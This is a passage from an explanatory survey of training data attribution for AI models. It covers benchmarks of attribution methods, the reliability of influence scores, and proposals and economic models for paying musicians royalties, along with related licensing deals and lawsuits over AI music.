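| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 / 28 s | 0.639 / 103 s | 0.633 / 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 / 10 s | 0.526 / 51 s | 0.437 / 73 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833 / 1,265 s | out of memory | out of memory |
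| TrackStar | 0.523 / 34 s | 0.332 / 289 s | 0.374 / 368 s |

The compressed versions average the scores from ten random selections of entries. They make the 7-billion-parameter model manageable, and the better one reaches a correlation of 0.633 in under three minutes. But the most accurate method ran only on the smallest model, and each training run had only 16 updates. Since errors build up over a run, these figures are weak evidence of accuracy over the many thousands of updates in full training.

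### Do the methods agree, and are they useful?

Two papers from November 2026, by researchers outside Ma's group, raise broader doubts. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 documents for each. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or shared words.

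Agreement between families of methods was low. Within a family, only the two embedding methods ranked the whole set of documents in much the same order. Methods in the same family agreed more often on which of two documents mattered more. On average, a simple model could predict one method's choice from another's scores more than three-quarters of the time. Shared-word methods often picked up repeated phrases in the instructions, while gradient methods tended to group examples that called for similar behaviour.

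This matters for Ma's tools, most of which use gradients, because changing the formula could reorder the contributors. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. But they compared the methods with each other, not with retraining, so low agreement does not mean all the methods are wrong. They also did not test AdamW-influence.

In the second paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A document that taught a model something may be of little use once the model has learned it, so a ranking of past influence is a poor guide to what to train on next. They want researchers to find out what makes influential data useful, turn that into a general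 rule for choosing data, and test the rule on new data. The rule should beat methods that need less computation, such as quality classifiers, when both have the same total computing budget, including the computation used for attribution.

Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments but discuss an earlier attempt to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Suppressing particular words and passages cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The influence scores were informative, but whole documents were the wrong unit. The choice of unit is the second of the survey's three questions.

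Ma's group has some evidence of practical use, though not of the kind Matlin and colleagues ask for. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on general instructions, discarding the half of each batch that they estimated would help least with summarising conversations. Perplexity on that task, a measure of prediction error, was 5.11 when they made the selection separately for each layer, against 6.31 without selection. Each training step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89. They compared selection with training on everything, so the result doesn't show whether a method that needs less compute, such as choosing examples that resemble conversations, would have done as well. The experiment also concerned fine-tuning, not pretraining.

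Matlin and colleagues nevertheless think AdamW-influence can help explain why a rule for choosing data fails. Comparing its estimates with the results of retraining a small model can show whether the rule or the estimates were wrong. Their standard does not settle the question of payment, since a work can deserve credit for what a model learned from it even if it would add nothing to the next model.

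### The CAREER award

In August 2026 the University of Illinois announced Ma's National Science Foundation CAREER award, a five-year grant of $660,307 for his project "Data Attribution and Curation for Web-Scale AI Systems". According to the university's School of Information Sciences, he hopes to build tools that help people decide which data to keep, remove, prioritise or pay for. The project will also produce open-source software, teaching materials and research opportunities for students, including some who have not yet started college.

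Ma argues that better attribution can make models more accurate, reliable and safe, while providing "a more transparent basis for recognizing and compensating the people whose content contributes". The safety argument depends on finding the data behind harmful or unreliable behaviour, and a developer can check a finding by removing that data and retraining a small model. Payments are harder to check this way because every contributor needs a score, and an error in one score can change what the others receive.

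## Royalties for music used to train AI

Ma and Deng began working on how to pay contributors in 2023, with a proposal for music. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a company selling AI-generated music should share its revenue with the owners of the training music, according to how much each piece influenced the model's output. By December 2025, Ma and Deng had greatly expanded the proposal with six co-authors, including Lakkaraju and Chris Donahue of Carnegie Mellon University.

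### From Content ID to Generative Content ID

One alternative to royalties is to filter out any output that resembles a copyrighted work. Deng and colleagues object that users can get around such filters, that strict filtering makes the model worse, and that musicians still earn nothing. Another alternative is a one-time licence, which is simpler to arrange, but a musician who has taken a flat fee gains nothing when the platform grows. The group sees copyright mainly as an incentive to create and thinks recurring payments preserve that incentive better.

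The precedent for these royalties is YouTube. Platforms used to remove videos that contained music without permission. YouTube's Content ID system instead recognises the music automatically and lets its owner collect the video's revenue, which owners have mostly chosen to do. The comparison is limited because an owner can still block a video, whereas withdrawing a song from a trained model would require retraining or machine unlearning.

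Content ID looks for a recording that is actually playing in the video. A generated song usually contains no such copy, so the group's version, Generative Content ID, has to estimate influence instead:

1. The platform pools its income from subscriptions, advertisements and licences.
2. It gives every training piece a score for its influence on each generated piece.
3. It multiplies the score by how much people used the generated piece, for example the number of streams, and divides the pool accordingly.

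The score is leave-one-out influence, measured on the log-likelihood of the generated piece, and the group calls credit of this kind causal attribution. For a training piece $m_i$ and a generated piece $\hat m$, the score is

$$I(m_i, \hat m) = \log P(\hat m; h_S) - \log P(\hat m; h_{S \setminus \{m_i\}}),$$

where $h_S$ is the model trained on the whole set *S* and the second model has trained on everything except $m_i$. If removing a song lowers the log-likelihood of a generated piece from −200 to −203, the song scores 3, and the model has become about 20 times less likely to produce that piece. A negative score means that the training piece made the output less likely.

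These models write music one event at a time, such as the start of a note. The log-likelihood of a passage is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its events, so the attribution scores for the events can also be summed to give the score for the passage. A platform can therefore work out the credit for a short clip as easily as for a whole song.

### Influence and similarity

The group approximated the scores with LoGra, an influence function that uses compressed gradients. In the smaller of two tests, they trained a model on 5,000 extracts of piano competition performances, mostly classical, and used it to generate 178 pieces. In the larger, they fine-tuned a model on 28,000 sequences from TheoryTab, a collection of pop melodies and chords transcribed by users, and generated 500 pieces. The larger test's setup resembles that of the model behind Hookpad Aria, a commercial songwriting tool.

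The group checked the scores by removing random sets of training pieces, retraining the model, and comparing the change in each generated piece's likelihood with the sum of the removed pieces' scores. LoGra's scores had an average rank correlation with the retraining results of 0.354 in the smaller setting and 0.410 in the larger. TRAK, another gradient method, reached 0.301 and 0.366, and random scores had correlations near zero.

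Deng and colleagues then ran the same check in the larger setting with perceived similarity, or how alike two pieces sound. They found almost no correlation between a training piece's similarity to the output and its influence on that output. The correlations were 0.016 and 0.014 for two measures based on audio models, MERT and CLAP, and 0.068 for a third, which counts matching melody notes.

The two approaches agreed on the most influential pieces, as the few training pieces with the highest average LoGra scores also sounded much more like the generated music than the rest did. Similarity rose again at the bottom of the ranking, most clearly with MERT, so a scheme based on similarity would also pay the owners of some pieces that sounded like the output but had made it less likely.

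Software may not process music the way people hear it, so the group also ran a listening study. Fifteen students rated pairs of generated and training pieces from 1 to 5. The training pieces came from the top, middle and bottom of the LoGra and MERT rankings. The students' ratings largely agreed with MERT's and showed the same rise at both ends of the LoGra ranking. The study was small, with 30 usable ratings per student, but it supports using software in place of listeners here.

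The group calls pieces that sound unlike the output but strongly affect it "hidden influencers". They looked for pieces whose LoGra scores were high relative to their MERT scores and retrained the model without them. The retrained model was significantly less likely to generate the target music than one retrained without randomly chosen pieces. A similarity-based royalty would miss these contributions. The group did not compare this with removing the pieces that sounded most like the output, so the experiment doesn't show which set matters more.

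### Turning scores into payments

A platform that has scores still needs a payout rule. The group simulated three, each of which pays only the *K* highest-scoring training pieces for each generated piece. Suppose a generated song earns $10 for three training pieces that score 6, 3 and 1:

| Rule | Score 6 | Score 3 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Proportional to score | $6.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
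| Weighted by rank (1, 1/2, 1/3) | $5.45 | $2.73 | $1.82 |

Weighting by rank ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the pieces had scored 6, 5.9 and 5.8, the top one would still get three times as much as the third.

In the larger setting, the group added up each training piece's income from all 500 generated pieces. The next table gives the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all pieces earn the same) to 1 (one piece earns everything), and the share of income that went to the top 1% of pieces.

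| Rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.983 / 59.6% | 0.864 / 13.0% | 0.466 / 4.3% | 0.262 / 2.6% |
| Proportional | 0.983 / 59.6% | 0.876 / 14.7% | 0.513 / 5.1% | 0.311 / 3.2% |
| Weighted by rank | 0.983 / 59.6% | 0.914 / 22.7% | 0.704 / 13.7% | 0.563 / 10.8% |

Paying more pieces reduces inequality, but the reduction is smallest when payments are weighted by rank. The extreme figures for *K* = 1 come mainly from the size of the simulation. With 500 generated pieces and one training piece paid for each, at most 500 of the 28,000 training pieces can earn anything, so the Gini coefficient can't fall below 0.982. A platform with millions of generated songs could spread the money much more widely under the same rule. Comparing the rules at a given *K* is more informative.

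The figures are also for pieces of music rather than people. A label that owns thousands of pieces would collect all their payments, so inequality between owners could be much greater. Deng and colleagues leave the choice of rule to platforms and say the best one may depend on the application.

### When the scores are noisy

A correlation of 0.41 means the scores account for only about 17% of the variation in the ranking of true effects. Randomness in retraining may explain some of the rest. The test also summed scores over sets of pieces, so individual errors could partly cancel, but each musician's payment would depend on the scores of their own pieces. Both models generated notes rather than sound, so the tests left out voices, instrumental tone and production, which are much of what a record label owns.

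In *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang et al., July 2026), Ma, Deng, Donahue and Xirui Jiang addressed these problems with Luyang Zhang and Beibei Li of Carnegie Mellon. They make the payment rule depend on how noisy attribution is, and they score an artist's or label's whole catalogue instead of single songs, since the catalogue's owner gets paid.

Let $a_j^*$ be the true contribution of catalogue *j* and $\hat a_j$ the measured one. The informativeness of the measurement is

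$$\mathcal I_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a_j, a_j^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_j)}.$$

This is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the measured one. If the measurement is the truth plus unrelated noise, it lies between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The platform pays the owner a fixed fee $f_j$ plus a royalty $\rho_j v_j$, where $v_j = \hat a_j \pi$ is the measured contribution multiplied by the platform's revenue $\pi$. The royalty rate $\rho_j$ is chosen to maximise

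$$\rho_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_j, a_j^*\pi) - \frac{\alpha_j}{2}\rho_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_j).$$

The first term rewards payments that rise and fall with the true contribution. The second is the cost of unpredictable income to the owner, and $\alpha_j$ measures how much the owner dislikes it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule:

$$\rho_j^* = \mathcal I_j / \alpha_j,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha_j = 2$, perfect attribution gives a royalty rate of 50%. If signal and noise are equally strong, $\mathcal I_j$ is 0.5 and the rate is 25%. If the signal is a twentieth as strong as the noise, the rate is about 2.4%, and nearly all the pay comes from the fixed fee.

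A platform that only wanted profit would not follow this rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their basic model it would pay no royalty, even with perfect attribution, because a royalty exposes owners to risk and the platform would have to raise the fixed fee to compensate them. The platform would need another reason to pay one, such as a regulator or auditor who wants payments to match contributions. In an extension of the model, musicians choose how much effort to put in. The best royalty rate can then be much higher because it rewards that effort, though this reason is weaker for recordings that already exist.

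The fixed fee may also be low. In the basic model, it is just enough to persuade the owner to sign, and this minimum falls as AI-generated music takes over the market for the owner's work. A large label with an irreplaceable catalogue could negotiate a higher fee, but an independent musician probably couldn't.

### Testing on recordings

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that generates sound directly, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each leaving out a different artist, and measured how much worse each version predicted 200 clips made by the full model. Removing an artist worsened the prediction in 97.6% of the 4,400 artist–clip pairs, so there was an effect for attribution methods to detect. The table compares the results of two such methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, with the retraining results.

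| Measure | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation across artists | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Linear correlation across artists | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Typical size of scores relative to true effects | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with more signal than noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but EKFAC's scores were typically about 1,500 times as large relative to the true effects. A factor common to all scores cancels out when owners divide a fixed sum in proportion to their scores, but not when a contract sets a royalty rate per unit of score. The platform could correct the scale by comparing the scores with the results of retraining, but attribution was meant to avoid retraining.

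With $\alpha_j = 2$, no artist's attribution was accurate enough for a mainly royalty-based contract. When the group assumed that artists mind risk less, one artist qualified under D-TRAK, a classical musician with 31 tracks, but EKFAC's scores for that musician had the opposite sign. The group estimates that current methods deliver about a tenth of the benefit of perfect attribution, and that delivering half would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high.

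A second test, which again used notes, covered 100 TheoryTab artists, and none of them qualified either. LoGra did better than TRAK, but its correlations were in the same low range as those for sound, far below the 0.410 it had reached in the earlier test with the same kind of model. That test compared large random sets of training pieces, whereas this one compared artists, which is closer to what a payment system must do.

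These results weaken the earlier case against flat fees. *Computational Copyright* recommends royalties because they grow with the platform, but by the later paper's measurements, attribution is still too noisy to base royalties on. The evidence is limited, since the audio test covered only 22 artists and a fine-tuned model, and for most artists the correlation between scores and true effects was not clearly different from zero. An intermediate option is to divide a share of revenue between owners in proportions fixed in advance, which requires no attribution.

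### Licences and lawsuits

Recent deals between music companies and AI developers look more like that intermediate option. In September 2026 the AI music company Suno released its v6 models, which it developed with Warner Music, BMG and Believe. Suno had agreed to retire its older models in a November 2025 settlement with Warner, according to Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). Suno shares part of its revenue with the partner labels, which decide how to pay their artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). The companies have not published the financial terms, so it is unclear whether the payments depend at all on attribution.

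Universal Music Group (2026) announced a deal with the audio company ElevenLabs for a platform on which fans will remix tracks by participating artists. The deal avoids much of the attribution problem. The source of a remix is known from the start, so an ordinary matching system could assign most of the credit.

Paying a label does not guarantee that musicians get the money. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Scoring whole catalogues would not settle such a dispute if the label owns the catalogue.

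Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. The first suit, from June 2024, covers 560 recordings, and another, filed in September 2026, covers 60,202 more. The companies claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's chief executive says the new models contain no data from either company. If a model learns from an older model's output, someone would have to trace the original music through both models. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors compound along such a chain.

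Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube but argues that this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law (PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). On October 30 it asked the court to pause the second case until the judge rules on fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), the main motions in the first case are due on June 22, 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before then.

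Other courts have begun to side with copyright owners. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won a case against Suno that *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls a landmark. In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled that an AI company's copying of Thomson Reuters material to build training data was not fair use (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The case did not concern music, but the record industry's trade body had backed Thomson Reuters.

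Attribution may matter less in these lawsuits than Deng and colleagues hope. To prove infringement, an owner traditionally has to show that the copier had access to the work and made something substantially similar. The group suggests that causal attribution could help prove access by showing that a particular song influenced a particular output. But Suno has already admitted downloading recordings, so the dispute is largely about whether it was allowed to, which an influence score can't show.

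### Should regulators require access to models?

Deng and colleagues argue that an outside auditor who can only judge whether a model's output sounds like a certain artist will miss artists whose music influenced the output without resembling it. Causal attribution needs the model's gradients and training data, which developers normally keep private. The group therefore wants regulators to require access to the inside of the model, and says regulators could also mandate royalty systems based on that access.

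The later paper gives two more reasons for outside oversight. First, if owners and the platform disagree about how accurate attribution is, some owners will leave and others will put in too much effort, and only disclosing the measured accuracy can fix this, not changing the contract. Second, an owner who could alter the scores would benefit from smoothing them, because someone who dislikes risk prefers steadier payments with the same average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform should calculate the scores itself, supervised by an auditor, a royalty collection society or a regulator.

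The same paper's measurements can be used to argue against mandatory access. Access to gradients helps set payments only if they depend on causal attribution, and fixed fees currently do better for almost every artist tested. A fixed fee or a simple revenue share requires a reliable list of the music in the training set, but not access to the model's internals. Access also does not guarantee a correct answer. EKFAC and D-TRAK both had full access to the same model, but their scores had opposite signs for several artists. To find out which was right, an auditor would have to retrain the model without each of those artists, which is far more expensive for a commercial model than for one fine-tuned on 475 tracks.

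The evidence against outside audits is also narrower than the policy conclusion. The group tested only three measures of similarity, and an outside auditor could run other tests. Those three measures picked out the most influential pieces, which may be enough to catch the clearest cases of copying, even if it is a poor basis for dividing royalties. *Computational Copyright* also does not weigh how access could harm developers, such as by putting trade secrets at risk. A narrower rule could give access only to an independent auditor, and only where a platform already pays by attribution score.
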